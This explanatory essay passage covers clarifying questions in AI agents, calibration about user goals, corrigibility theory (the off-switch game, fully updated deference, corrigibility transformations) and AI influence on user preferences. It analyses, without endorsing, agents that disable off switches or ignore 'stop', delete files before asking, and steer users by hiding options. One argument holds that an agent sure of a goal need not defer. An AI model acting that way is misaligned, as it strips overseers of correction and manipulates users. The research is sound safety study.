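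This method needs only a single reply from the model. Other methods use the probabilities of individual words, which companies often don't reveal, or compare several replies at every step, which is slow and expensive.

Matsnev tested the method on online shopping and simulated household tasks, half of which left out important details. He measured how well the agent's questions matched the incomplete requests, using a standard score:

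F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision here is how often the request was incomplete when the agent asked a question, and recall is how often the agent asked when the request was incomplete. F1 combines the two. On the household tasks, the method's average F1 across five models was 73% higher than with a method that produces a single confidence number, and 36% higher than with one that also keeps that number in the record. On the shopping tasks, it had the highest F1 of the three methods for every model.

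These are large gains, but the comparison is fairly weak. Half the requests are incomplete, so an agent that asks every time has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67. F1 cannot exceed 1, so a 73% improvement implies that the single-number method averaged at most 0.58 on the household tasks, which is worse than asking every time.

The score also counts a question asked at any point in the task, so an agent that deletes the photos and then asks which ones to keep gets the same credit as one that asks first. In AuthorizationBench, most of the agents that both overstepped and asked a question overstepped before they first asked.

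### Training a model to ask informative questions

Matsnev's method uses only instructions, but researchers can also train a model to ask clarifying questions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, a small separate model called a clarifier works alongside an agent that handles customer-service requests for shops and airlines. After the agent uses a tool, such as one that looks up an order, the clarifier can ask the user a question or let the agent continue.

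During training, the clarifier drafts several possible questions and a simulated user answers each one. The researchers have a written statement of what the user really wants, and they calculate how probable the clarifier's own model finds this statement with and without the new question and answer. The reward is

R = (1/L) × [log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)]

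where L is the number of tokens in the statement, so that long goals don't count for more than short ones. Suppose the goal is a single token, and the answer raises its probability from 20% to 80%. The reward is then the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. If the answer makes the true goal seem less likely, the reward is negative, and if the clarifier asks nothing, the reward is 0. Training makes the questions that scored above the average of their group more likely.

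The simulated user gives out information only when a question is specific and relevant, much like the operator in Ask2Decide. If it revealed the goal in response to any question, the clarifier would earn high rewards for generic questions.

One experiment compared several versions of the clarifier, all using a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B:

| | Tasks completed | Times the clarifier was used, per task |
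|---|---|---|
| No clarifier | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained clarifier | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a language model's ratings of its questions | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Trained on information gain | 17.8% | 1.3 |

The untrained clarifier intervened most often but did not help the agent. Training it on ratings of question quality lowered the agent's average success, because success rose on shop tasks but fell sharply on airline tasks. The version trained on information gain helped the most while intervening least often, even though it was trained only on shop tasks.

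The improvement is still small, at about two more completed tasks out of 115 for the shop and one or two out of 50 for the airline. Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised the success rate by 3.7% and added 0.3 steps per task.

This method would also need changes before anyone used it on a photos folder. The clarifier can ask a question only after the agent has used a tool. That works for looking up an order, but it is too late if the tool has deleted a photo. Training also requires a written statement of the user's true goal. Researchers can supply one when the user has left something out of her request, but not when she hasn't yet decided what she wants.

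### What it would take to measure calibration about goals

Tests of clarification mostly record whether agents ask questions and whether their tasks succeed. Neither measure shows how much probability an agent gave to its interpretation of the user's goal. GLM-5.3 Flash may have asked so little because it was sure the records were complete, or it may have been able to identify the gaps but gone ahead without asking. These problems would need different fixes, and the gap in XYBench between what models choose and what they write suggests that both are possible.

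When researchers measure agents' calibration, as Matsnev does, they typically compare an agent's confidence with whether it completed the task. This is only a rough measure of how well the agent judges its understanding of the user's goal, because a shopping agent can understand exactly what someone wants and still fail to find it, or misread the request and happen to buy something acceptable. Anthropic's figures on how often Claude Code asks questions come from ordinary use by people with real goals, but they don't include what those people wanted.

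A direct test would have people use agents for their own tasks. Before acting, each agent would record a probability for each possible reading of the request, and afterwards the people would say what they had meant. This should work reasonably well for unstated goals, as long as the researchers ask before people get used to what the agent produced.

Such a study would have to be fairly large, because the errors that matter most are rare. Suppose an agent always claims to be 98% sure of its reading but is right only 90% of the time. The chance that it gets 20 readings in a row right, and so looks perfectly trustworthy, is

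0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

With 50 readings, the chance falls to about 0.5%. All 50 must be cases where the agent claimed to be nearly certain, and preferably where it was about to do something serious. An agent that is well calibrated about folder names might still be overconfident about deletion.

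## Whether uncertainty about goals makes an agent accept correction

An overconfident agent does less harm if people can stop it. Stuart Russell and his colleagues think an agent will let people stop it if it is uncertain about its goal. The agent's only objective is to do what the user wants, so her telling it to stop is evidence that its plan was wrong. Researchers have disagreed for about ten years over whether uncertainty is enough to make an agent corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down.

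### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot considering a single action. A person knows the action's value to her, *U*, but the robot doesn't. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. Switching the robot off has a value of 0.

A rational person blocks the action if *U* is negative and otherwise allows it. The robot's options are therefore worth

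- acting immediately: E[*U*]
- waiting for her decision: E[max(*U*, 0)]
- switching itself off: 0

where E is the average over everything the robot considers possible. Waiting is never worse than the other two, because she removes the harmful cases and keeps the rest. If the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

Suppose an agent plans to merge all the folders in the owner's photo collection. Merging is worth 10 if she would like it and −10 if she wouldn't. If the agent is 60% sure that she would, merging immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If it is 99% sure, merging immediately is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9. The agent should wait even when it is nearly certain, but the advantage of waiting shrinks from 4 points to 0.1.

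The argument works only if the robot treats her decision as evidence about *U*. If it treated being switched off as a random event, it would have no reason to keep the switch working.

### When the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no one else aboard. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

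Adults make mistakes too. Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, whether or not she would like the folders merged. For the agent that is 99% sure, waiting is now worth

0.99 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.05 × 10 = 9.4

which is less than the 9.8 from merging immediately, so it doesn't wait. The agent that is 60% sure still should, because waiting is worth 5.5 and merging only 2. With these payoffs, an agent that is inclined to act should wait only if it is more likely to be wrong than she is, so the break-even point is 95% confidence. A larger possible loss moves that point. If the action were deleting her duplicates, with a loss of 40 if she didn't want that, the agent should wait until it was about 98.7% sure.

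*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small chance of a misleading answer can make it better for an assistant to act without asking. In its example, an assistant is considering an expensive hotel for its user and thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90. Booking immediately is worth 40 on average, and waiting for her approval is worth 40.5 if her answer is reliable. Her answer might mislead the assistant because it mishears her, or because she is lying or deceiving herself. If the chance of this is above about 1.2%, the assistant should book without asking. The threshold is low because a bad booking loses little compared with what a good one gains.

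Neth also points out that deferring to someone is different from learning from her. If the agent that is 99% sure about merging the folders hears "stop", Bayes' rule lowers its confidence to 84%. Merging is still worth 6.8, so the agent learns from her answer but still merges the folders. Whether it obeys depends on how confident it was beforehand. Neth argues that designers turned to uncertainty because they couldn't write down what people want, and the right starting probabilities are presumably just as hard to write down.

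He adds that some agents might avoid the information. An agent may avoid evidence that could mislead it if it gives extra weight to the worst case or isn't certain it will update its beliefs correctly.

An agent that ignores an order may still be doing the right thing. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who found that when a person isn't perfectly rational, an agent that acts on her underlying preferences can serve her better than one that follows her instructions literally. This depends on the agent having a good model of her.

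Designers can't solve the problem by making an agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that excess uncertainty reduces that value more when the robot has more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

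### When the agent has nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that uncertainty about goals does not make an agent accept correction, even if people never make mistakes, because the agent can get rid of its uncertainty. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains his objection and includes a short debate between him and Russell.

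Suppose the agent has narrowed the owner's goal down to two layouts that it considers equally likely. The right one is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. As the agent starts work, she reaches for the off switch. Guessing between the layouts has an expected value of 5. If the agent lets her switch it off, she will organise the photos herself, less thoroughly, which is worth 7. It therefore prefers being switched off to guessing, as Russell would hope. But it could also keep itself running, find out which layout she prefers and produce that one, which is worth 10.

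A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. The off-switch game leaves out this option because its robot can learn about *U* only from the person's decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation.

This would do little harm if the owner really wanted one of the two layouts. But she may care most that her mother can still find the pictures, and neither layout allows that. The agent can then learn exactly which layout she prefers, run out of questions and have no reason left to stop. An agent that can foresee this already has a reason to avoid being switched off.

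In Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, Yudkowsky would instead like the agent to reason that its designers may have made errors, including in its rule for learning from people, and that they need to be able to see and fix those errors. The agent couldn't treat this possibility as one more uncertainty to average over, because the averaging might be wrong. Nobody has worked out how to express this mathematically.

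### A sign error that no instruction can fix

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can make an uncertain robot ignore people. (CIRL is the original name for assistance games.) The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. In 10% of robots, a programmer's sign error makes the robot calculate the −50 as +54.

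The faulty robot doesn't know which case it is in, and it treats the person's instructions as evidence. But it values the risky action at 2 in one case and 54 in the other. Both are higher than the safe action's value of 1, so nothing the person says can make it choose the safe action, and an off switch doesn't help if the robot can decide whether to obey it. The robot loses 50 points in 5% of games, or 2.5 points per game on average. Even if it earned the maximum of 2 in every other game, it would average −0.6.

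Carey then considers a robot with a fixed rule to shut down on command. The person can ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it starts the risky one, which gives an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route where the switch doesn't work, it takes that route and the losses return.

The off-switch theorem doesn't apply to the faulty robot because its beliefs are wrong in a way that more evidence can't fix. Carey argues that people need an off switch for when everything else has failed. He would rather they rely on one small part of the program that they can check than on all of an agent's beliefs about what people value.

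### Whether this is a problem with uncertainty

Russell replied to Yudkowsky that an agent could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given the true goal a probability of zero. He argued that if the agent instead settled on a goal that gave people 99.9% of the value they could have had, people would probably still be far better off than without its help. He also pointed out that staying switched on to gather information is an action, so the agent should announce it and let people refuse, unless the action is certain to be harmless.

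Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops gathering evidence once the drawbacks of gathering more outweigh the benefits, which can happen long before the agent is certain. He expects any learning rule people can currently write down to end up far from what they value. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two men disagree mainly about whether an agent can form a wrong model of people that nobody can correct.

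A more direct reply to Yudkowsky is that an agent that has learned the goal has no need to defer. If the owner wants her folders merged and says "stop" by mistake, she is better off if the agent continues. If the agent is wrong about what she wants, the error comes from its starting probabilities or its model of people, and such errors would undermine almost any design. On this view, designers should focus on giving agents accurate beliefs, although competition may push them to reward effective action instead.

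This is logically sound, but the critics wanted corrigibility to protect people if designers got an agent's beliefs wrong. Uncertainty can't provide that protection because it is part of those beliefs. It may still be useful for a long time, since an agent with much left to learn has good reason to ask questions and accept correction. Researchers may also improve their models of human behaviour as agents become more capable.

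### Treating a correction as a deliberate signal

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac studied a robot that helps a person build a shape from blocks. The robot could be uncertain which shape she wanted and still be impossible to correct, because it interpreted her moves as if she were working alone. If it instead treats her moves as deliberate signals, a single move can correct it, even when it starts out 99% sure that she wants a different shape. It is encouraging that a confident agent can still be easy to correct.

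But this assumes that the person is almost perfectly rational. If the robot expected her to send the wrong signal 5% of the time, one signal would raise the probability of the right shape from 1% to only 16%, and the robot would still build the wrong one. The game also has no off switch, so the person can correct the robot only by steering it towards another goal on its list.

### Building in deference separately

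*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes deference as leaving certain decisions to people, possibly even when the system believes it better understands what is right. The robot in the off-switch game instead waits only as long as it estimates that waiting is better. Designers who want the stronger kind of deference have to add it separately.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent separate scores for five things, in order of importance: waiting for the person's decision, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding lasting side effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no success at the task can make up for a failure to wait. For example, merging the folders can change the task score by at most 20 points, from −10 to 10. If acting without approval loses the agent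 100 points, it will wait whether it is 60% or 99.99% sure, and however often the person makes mistakes.

Nayebi proves that an agent with these scores is corrigible. If it has to learn the scores from data, the chance of failure depends on how large its errors are. This leaves the designer with less to do, but the deference score still has to work in situations that weren't in the data. He also proves that there is no general way to tell whether an agent that attackers have modified will ever stop being corrigible.

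The agent in Nayebi's basic model asks for approval before every action, which is likely to cause approval fatigue. But his guarantee that the agent will do more good than harm assumes that the person stays alert and switches the agent off whenever continuing would be worse than stopping. He shows that without such assumptions, an agent can be perfectly corrigible and still do more harm than good.

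Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that the off-switch game works only for an agent that already tries to satisfy people's preferences, and that nobody knows how to guarantee this. His method modifies any goal, including a bad one, so that an agent pursuing it accepts changes to it.

Suppose a finished task is worth 10 to an agent, it can disable its off switch at a cost of 1, and there is a 60% chance that someone will try to stop it. The agent can also simply refuse to stop. Hudson's method scores each action as if the agent were going to refuse, then adds a small bonus, here 0.1, if it agrees to stop:

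| What the agent does | Original value | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Works and refuses to stop | 10 | 10 |
| Works and agrees to stop | 4 | 10.1 |
| Disables the switch and refuses to stop | 9 | 9 |
| Disables the switch and agrees to stop | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent does best by refusing to stop under the original goal, but under the new goal it does best by working normally and agreeing to stop. It then has no reason to give up anything to disable the switch. The method scores the agent one step at a time, using a prediction of later consequences, so the agent gains nothing by protecting its goal for the future.

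Hudson tested this in two small grid worlds. In the first, an agent had to reach a target and could disable both proper and improper shutdown signals on the way. With his method, it usually disabled only the improper ones, which it almost never did with the other training methods. In the second, an agent picking fruit could receive an order to pick only ripe fruit. A large reward for accepting the order also worked fairly well, but the agent often ignored ripe fruit next to it and went to get the order instead.

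The method hasn't yet been tried on large language models. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may also do permanent damage before anyone corrects it. For example, an agent that stops as soon as the owner of the photos folder objects can't restore the pictures it has already deleted.

*The Veto Variable* describes another proposal, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, to give agents incomplete preferences so that they are neutral about how long they keep running. Such an agent wouldn't need to be uncertain about its goal to accept being shut down.

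### Tasks where the evidence never runs out

An agent working on someone's photos is unlikely to learn everything about her goal, because the goal can change. The agent described earlier allowed a 5% chance at each step that her goal had been redrawn, so it was never more than 97.5% sure of her goal when it started a step. It therefore never reached the point that worries Yudkowsky, where an agent has nothing left to learn.

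But it may still ignore her. Suppose it is 97.5% sure and she gives the wrong answer 5% of the time:

| | Merge the folders | Delete the duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Value of acting immediately | 9.5 | 8.75 |
| Value of waiting for her decision | 9.25 | 9.2 |
| Value of continuing after she says "stop" | 3.4 | −6.4 |

When a person's goals can change, the agent still defers to them if a mistake would do enough harm, or if people change their minds often enough compared with how often they say the wrong thing. The agent should wait before deleting but not before merging, and it will keep merging even if the person tells it to stop. If asking the person also carries a penalty of 2, the agent shouldn't wait in either case, though it will still stop deleting if told to.

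If she says "stop" a second time, the agent's confidence that she wants the folders merged falls to about 10%, and it stops. This assumes that the agent treats the second "stop" as new evidence. If it has decided that she misunderstands what merging does, it may expect her to keep objecting and learn little from each objection.

Unlike the off-switch game, everyday work also involves a series of decisions. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* considers a robot with 100 rounds and two possible actions. If the person tells it to shut down after it proposes the first action, it learns that the action is bad, but it stays on and proposes the second, which might be useful in the 99 rounds left. Letting the person also reply "wait" solves this particular problem. She can then reject a proposal without shutting the robot down, so the robot can infer from a shutdown command that nothing else it might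 do is worthwhile.

People also make more mistakes when judging long plans. The robot can ask about one small step at a time, but a household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be useless. The post argues that researchers should treat corrigibility as a matter of degree. In its examples, a robot that ignored a shutdown order usually paused or acted cautiously, and was unlikely to go ahead with the rejected plan. The agent that keeps merging folders is an exception, because it thinks the order was probably a mistake.

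Changing goals don't solve Carey's problem either. An agent that expects the owner to keep switching between sorting by year and sorting by event may remain uncertain forever and still not consider that her mother uses the folder. It may also misunderstand how the owner's preferences develop. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who makes poor choices at first and gradually improves. It gives methods for learning that person's preferences with guarantees in some settings and proves that no such method exists in others.

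In everyday tasks, an agent has a simpler reason to defer, even if it knows the goal perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention in a footnote that the person may know a fact the robot doesn't. The owner may say "stop" because her laptop battery is about to die, or because her mother has just called, unable to find a picture. An agent that treats "stop" only as evidence about layouts will miss such reasons.

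Today's agents probably don't make any of these calculations. Astral Codex Ten's post points out that the way developers train language models leaves no obvious place for uncertainty about goals, though Russell replied that future systems may combine such models with more programmable parts. The theorems are therefore little help in predicting whether a current agent will stop. They are more useful for deciding what to leave to an agent's judgement. An agent can use its uncertainty to decide when to ask, since a bad estimate usually leads to a needless question or a mistake that the owner can interrupt. But if it also uses that estimate to decide whether to obey "stop", a single error can both cause a mistake and prevent the owner from correcting it. A fixed rule to obey "stop", preferably enforced by software outside the model, avoids this.

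The rule has to specify what stopping means, because switching off isn't always harmless, although the off-switch game assumes it is. *ARCHES* gives the example of an AI system that runs a city's electrical grid and could kill many people by shutting the grid down because one person told it to. An agent told to stop halfway through moving a file should finish or reverse that move, stop, and then tell the owner which files it has already moved.

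## When the agent's help changes what the person wants

An agent can obey "stop" every time and still influence what someone wants, because it decides what she sees before she has any reason to object. Suppose an agent helps 100 people who want their photos organised but have no arrangement in mind. It could offer them a timeline or an album for each child. It predicts that 90% will accept the timeline, shows them only that, and 90 people accept. The prediction was correct, but 60 of the 100 would have chosen the albums if they had seen both layouts, so at least 50 of the people who accepted the timeline would have chosen differently.

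The agent forecast what people would do after seeing only the timeline, and most people will take a decent layout over nine thousand loose files. If 90% would also have accepted the albums when shown only those, the agent could have been perfectly calibrated whichever layout it showed. Its calibration doesn't show whether people got the layout they would have liked best.

Aiming for confidence can even make things worse, because an agent can become more confident by showing people fewer options. When people see both layouts, the best available forecast is 60% albums and 40% timeline, which leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty about what each person will choose. Showing only the timeline cuts this to 0.47 bits. An agent rewarded for confident, accurate forecasts will therefore do better by not showing the albums.

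### Evidence that talking to an AI changes preferences

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people recalled an emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with a chatbot or another person. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a partner for five minutes of texting, so some people didn't get the partner they had chosen. People rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had chosen the AI. Yet talking to it made people more willing to choose an AI next time, even if they had originally wanted a human. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations with an AI shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

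The random assignment is good evidence that the conversations caused the change, but it doesn't show that the change was bad. Before the experiment, people expected a human to be more supportive than a chatbot, and some may have learned that the chatbot was better than they thought. To an observer, this can look the same as being steered.

### A model in which the agent can change the person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the standard model of step-by-step decisions to cover this. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, has these parts:

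- *S*, the possible states of the world
- *Θ*, the possible "cognitive states" of the person, which cover anything that affects her judgement, including preferences, beliefs and emotions
- *A*, the agent's actions
- *T*(*s′*, *θ′* | *s*, *θ*, *a*), the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given the current ones and the agent's action
- *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s′*), the reward that a person in cognitive state *θ* would give to a step

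In this model, unlike the basic assistance game, *θ* can change at every step, and the agent's actions affect how it changes. The model also lets a person in one state judge what happens to her in another, because someone can object now to being deceived later, even if she would be happy then. Carroll and colleagues say an agent influences a person if her cognitive states develop differently than they would have if the agent had done nothing.

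In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Doing so turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and stopping turns him back. These are the rewards per step:

| | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by Bob as he is now | −100 | 10 |
| Judged by Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy material now, even if he would enjoy it later. If he became a conspiracy theorist, he would want to see it, even if he would later lose interest. No course of action is best according to both versions of Bob, so someone has to decide which version's judgement counts.

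### Eight ways to decide whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The scores below are for ten steps, starting with Bob as he is now.

| Who judges each step | Always show | Never show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at that step | 800 | 100 | Rewards making him easier to please |
| Bob as he is at the end | 1,000 | 100 | Rewards any change he ends up approving of |
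| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 | 100 | Can lock in his starting preferences |
| Bob as he would have been without the system | −1,000 | 100 | Ignores improvements the system could bring about |
| Bob at that step, but the system may not influence him | Not allowed | 100 | Often leaves little but doing nothing |
| Bob at that step, looking only one step ahead | −100 | 10 | Misses later harm |
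| One version of Bob that the designer picks | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | The designer has to know which version is right |
| Every possible Bob, compared with doing nothing | Not allowed | Allowed | Often leaves only doing nothing |

For example, the 800 in the top row is the sum of one step at −100, before Bob has changed, and nine at 100. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems that learn from clicks come closest to this objective. They compare the usual training of language models to judging by what Bob wants at the end, because people rate a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

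Judging by Bob's starting preferences looks safe in the table only because he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, then by that standard the system should keep him one, and lead him back to those beliefs if he drifts away.

This objective can also give an agent a reason to change someone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. An agent that serves his starting preferences urges him to become a poet and then to remain one, although by then he rates every step at −10. An agent that serves the preferences he would have had without its influence does the same, because he would have kept his ambition.

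Making the agent plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help either. If Bob judges each step as it happens, showing him conspiracy theories scores 0 over two steps, and doing nothing scores 20. Over three steps, showing him the theories scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30, so a shorter plan protects him. But a short plan also favours clickbait, because it counts the immediate click and leaves out the later loss of trust.

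The last objective in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD. It lets an agent follow a plan only if every possible version of the person considers the plan at least as good as doing nothing. Among those plans, the agent picks one that no other permitted plan beats for one version of the person without being worse for another. Showing Bob conspiracy theories even once lowers the total for his present self from 100 to −10, so the system must do nothing.

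That seems right for Bob, but Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has exercised, she is glad of them and wants them even when she is tired. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of converting Bob, though some would call the nudge paternalistic. A rule based only on the numbers must treat the two cases the same way.

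ParetoUD was too cautious to help Diana, but it puts no limit on steering people between the layouts. Suppose someone used to the timeline values it at 10, the albums at 6 and the original mess at 0, while someone used to the albums values them at 10, the timeline at 6 and the mess at 0. Both prefer either layout to the mess, so ParetoUD lets the agent show only the timeline or only the albums. Judging by the preferences the person ends up with is worse. If the agent sometimes confuses the two children, so that even people who love the albums rate them at 9, then under this rule the agent should steer everyone towards the timeline, because people who end up wanting a timeline are easier to satisfy.

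Carroll and colleagues assume that the agent knows all the rewards and exactly how each action will change the person, so the difficulty remains even for an agent with no uncertainty about the person. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably well without a theory of which of a person's selves to serve.

### Putting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence what people want and propose limits on how they may do so. An agent should avoid setting a person's momentary wants against her deeper values or increasing the factual errors that her preferences rest on. It should also act in ways she ultimately endorses. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

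They also want to cap how much an agent changes someone. At each step *t*, they measure

distance between (expected *θ* at *t* with the agent) and (expected *θ* at *t* under a baseline)

The agent has to keep this distance below a limit at each step, and keep the total below another limit.

Suppose 40% of people would settle on a timeline if they organised their photos alone, but 90% do when the agent shows them only the timeline. A limit of 20 percentage points would rule out this 50-point shift. However, most of these people would probably never have organised their photos alone. If the baseline is a person with a messy folder and no opinion about layouts, even showing her both layouts changes her a lot. Kanwal and Tran say the right baseline depends on the setting, and for an educational system it might be a human tutor. For the photos, it might be a tidy friend with no stake in the result.

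They don't specify the limits or how to measure distance, and they haven't tested the idea. They also think stricter requirements should apply to systems with more influence, so an agent that sorts one folder would need less checking than a companion someone talks to every day.

A limit for each person can miss small changes in the same direction across many people. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends Carroll and colleagues' concern from one user to whole populations. If millions of people use the same agent and it always shows the timeline first, far fewer families may end up with albums, even if the effect on each family is slight.

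### What the person would say afterwards

A natural test is whether she is happy with the result. Economists and lawyers have debated this test for nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented without removing any options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges, proposed that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) discusses an objection from Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values.

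The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes transformative experiences, such as falling in love for the first time, as radically changing both what someone knows and what she cares about. Sebo and Paul (2021), in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, argue that because we can't fully anticipate such changes, they limit how rationally and authentically we can plan. An agent's help with a folder structure changes a person far less, but it raises the same problem of planning around changes she can't fully anticipate.

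*As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) concludes that for life-changing choices the test may give no single answer, because people might be happy either way. The same can happen with ordinary choices. *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, whose default health plan is cheap and basic. She prefers it and doesn't want to switch. If her default were a more generous plan, she would prefer that one.

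The same is true of the layouts. The 90 people who accepted the timeline may still like it a year later, but they might have liked the albums just as much. The agent can use later endorsement to rule out layouts that people come to hate, but not to choose between two good ones.

People may still approve of AI help that misled them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, found that some users adopted false beliefs that an AI had validated and then acted on them, for example by ending relationships or moving home. Most of these users still expressed belief rather than regret. Other users regretted sending personal messages that the AI had drafted, and one said "it wasn't me". Regret is therefore a useful warning sign, but its absence is weak evidence that the help was good. The study could also detect regret only when users told the AI about it.

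### What the person would say beforehand

An agent could instead ask for her approval before it influences her. If she has no view about layouts, she can't approve the timeline in advance, but she can approve how the agent helps her. The agent may show her only the timeline if she says "Pick something sensible and show me", but not if she says "Show me what's possible". Asking how she wants to be helped is the most practical way to get consent from someone with an unformed goal, because she probably has a view on that.

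A person who consents in advance can get stuck with that choice if the agent treats it as final. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. If the assistant refuses, it overrides what she wants now. If it agrees, it ignores a request she made because she expected this moment. The case of the photo owner is easier because she didn't ask the agent to hold her to anything. If she gets bored with "what's possible", the agent can just pick a layout.

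### Showing a fair range of options

Showing both layouts directly addresses the agent's original fault. It also fits the idea that an agent should serve the preferences a person would have if she were better informed. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider this idea a partial solution. It works when a person's preference changes because she has learned something, such as how the albums look, but not when she has simply grown used to one layout. In that case, her new preference is no better informed than her old one.

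They also discuss giving weight to a person's past, present and future selves, but philosophers disagree about what the weights should be. For the photos, the weights may not matter, because if she is undecided now and would be equally happy later with whichever layout she got, every set of weights produces a tie.

Even a choice between two layouts can be presented unfairly. Suppose 30 of the 100 people firmly prefer the timeline, 50 firmly prefer the albums and 20 will take whichever comes first. If the timeline comes first, 50 people choose each layout. If the albums come first, 30 choose the timeline and 70 choose the albums. Randomizing the order gives an average of 40 for the timeline and 60 for the albums, which removes the systematic bias but leaves 20 people's layouts to chance. The agent also decides which children's pictures to use in the samples and how to describe each layout.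 It chose these two layouts out of dozens, so she may never learn that it could have sorted her photos by place.

### Leaving room to change her mind

The agent can keep a record of the original folders and offer to rebuild them, or to switch to the other layout, at any time. This takes little effort and protects anyone who is unhappy with the layout. It does less for someone the agent has steered, because she doesn't want to switch.

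Kanwal and Tran review research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preferences were already weak or uncertain. People with unformed goals are likely to have such preferences, so the agent should show them the alternatives before they commit to an option, while seeing the alternatives can still affect their choice.

No single standard is enough, but together the standards rule out a good deal. An agent that asks how she wants to be helped, shows both layouts in random order and keeps the original arrangement has done most of what we could reasonably ask. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach a similar position by arguing that a good assistant would not presume to know her values. When a choice is hard, it would help her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It would let her values grow through exploration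 and reflection, or even drift, but would not manipulate or restrict them. They think society should settle the details of this role collectively. Someone must still decide what counts as helping values grow and what counts as manipulating them, but this approach focuses on how the agent behaved instead of how satisfied she is at the end.

### If all advice is influence

Kanwal and Tran write that influence on preferences is neither bad nor avoidable, and Carroll and colleagues likewise say that ignoring it doesn't solve the problem. An agent that refuses to suggest any layout still affects the result, because the owner will probably give up and keep the mess. On this view, designers should aim for good influence rather than no influence.

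This is correct but incomplete, because "good" can mean good for her in the agent's opinion. Suppose the agent has read that looking through family albums makes people happier, so it hides the timeline. It may be right about the average person. *Positive Alignment*, which argues that AI systems should support human flourishing, warns that such a system can become paternalistic if it has hidden views about the good life and presents its nudges as benevolent. What makes a life go well varies with culture, person and circumstances. The paper therefore distinguishes guidance a person has authorised from goals someone else has defined for her. Users should be able to choose a system that simply follows instructions, or one that holds them to their long-term aims.

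An agent that is humble about what is good for her can still offer its view. It can say, "Some people enjoy albums more, but a timeline makes it easier to find a particular picture." This also influences her, but she can question it, ignore it or ask for evidence, which she can't do with a layout she never saw. The agent can check whether its influence would still work if it explained what it was doing. For example, most people would ask to see the albums if the agent said, "I showed you only the timeline because it was easier for me to make."

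### What the agent can be calibrated about

When the owner had an unstated goal, the agent was uncertain about a fact that already existed. When the goal is unformed, the agent can still make forecasts that prove right or wrong if they specify the conditions. The right probability was 90% for "She will accept the timeline if I show her nothing else" and 40% for a better forecast, "She will choose the timeline after seeing both layouts in random order." The 50-point difference measures how much of the timeline's success came from the agent's choice of what to show.

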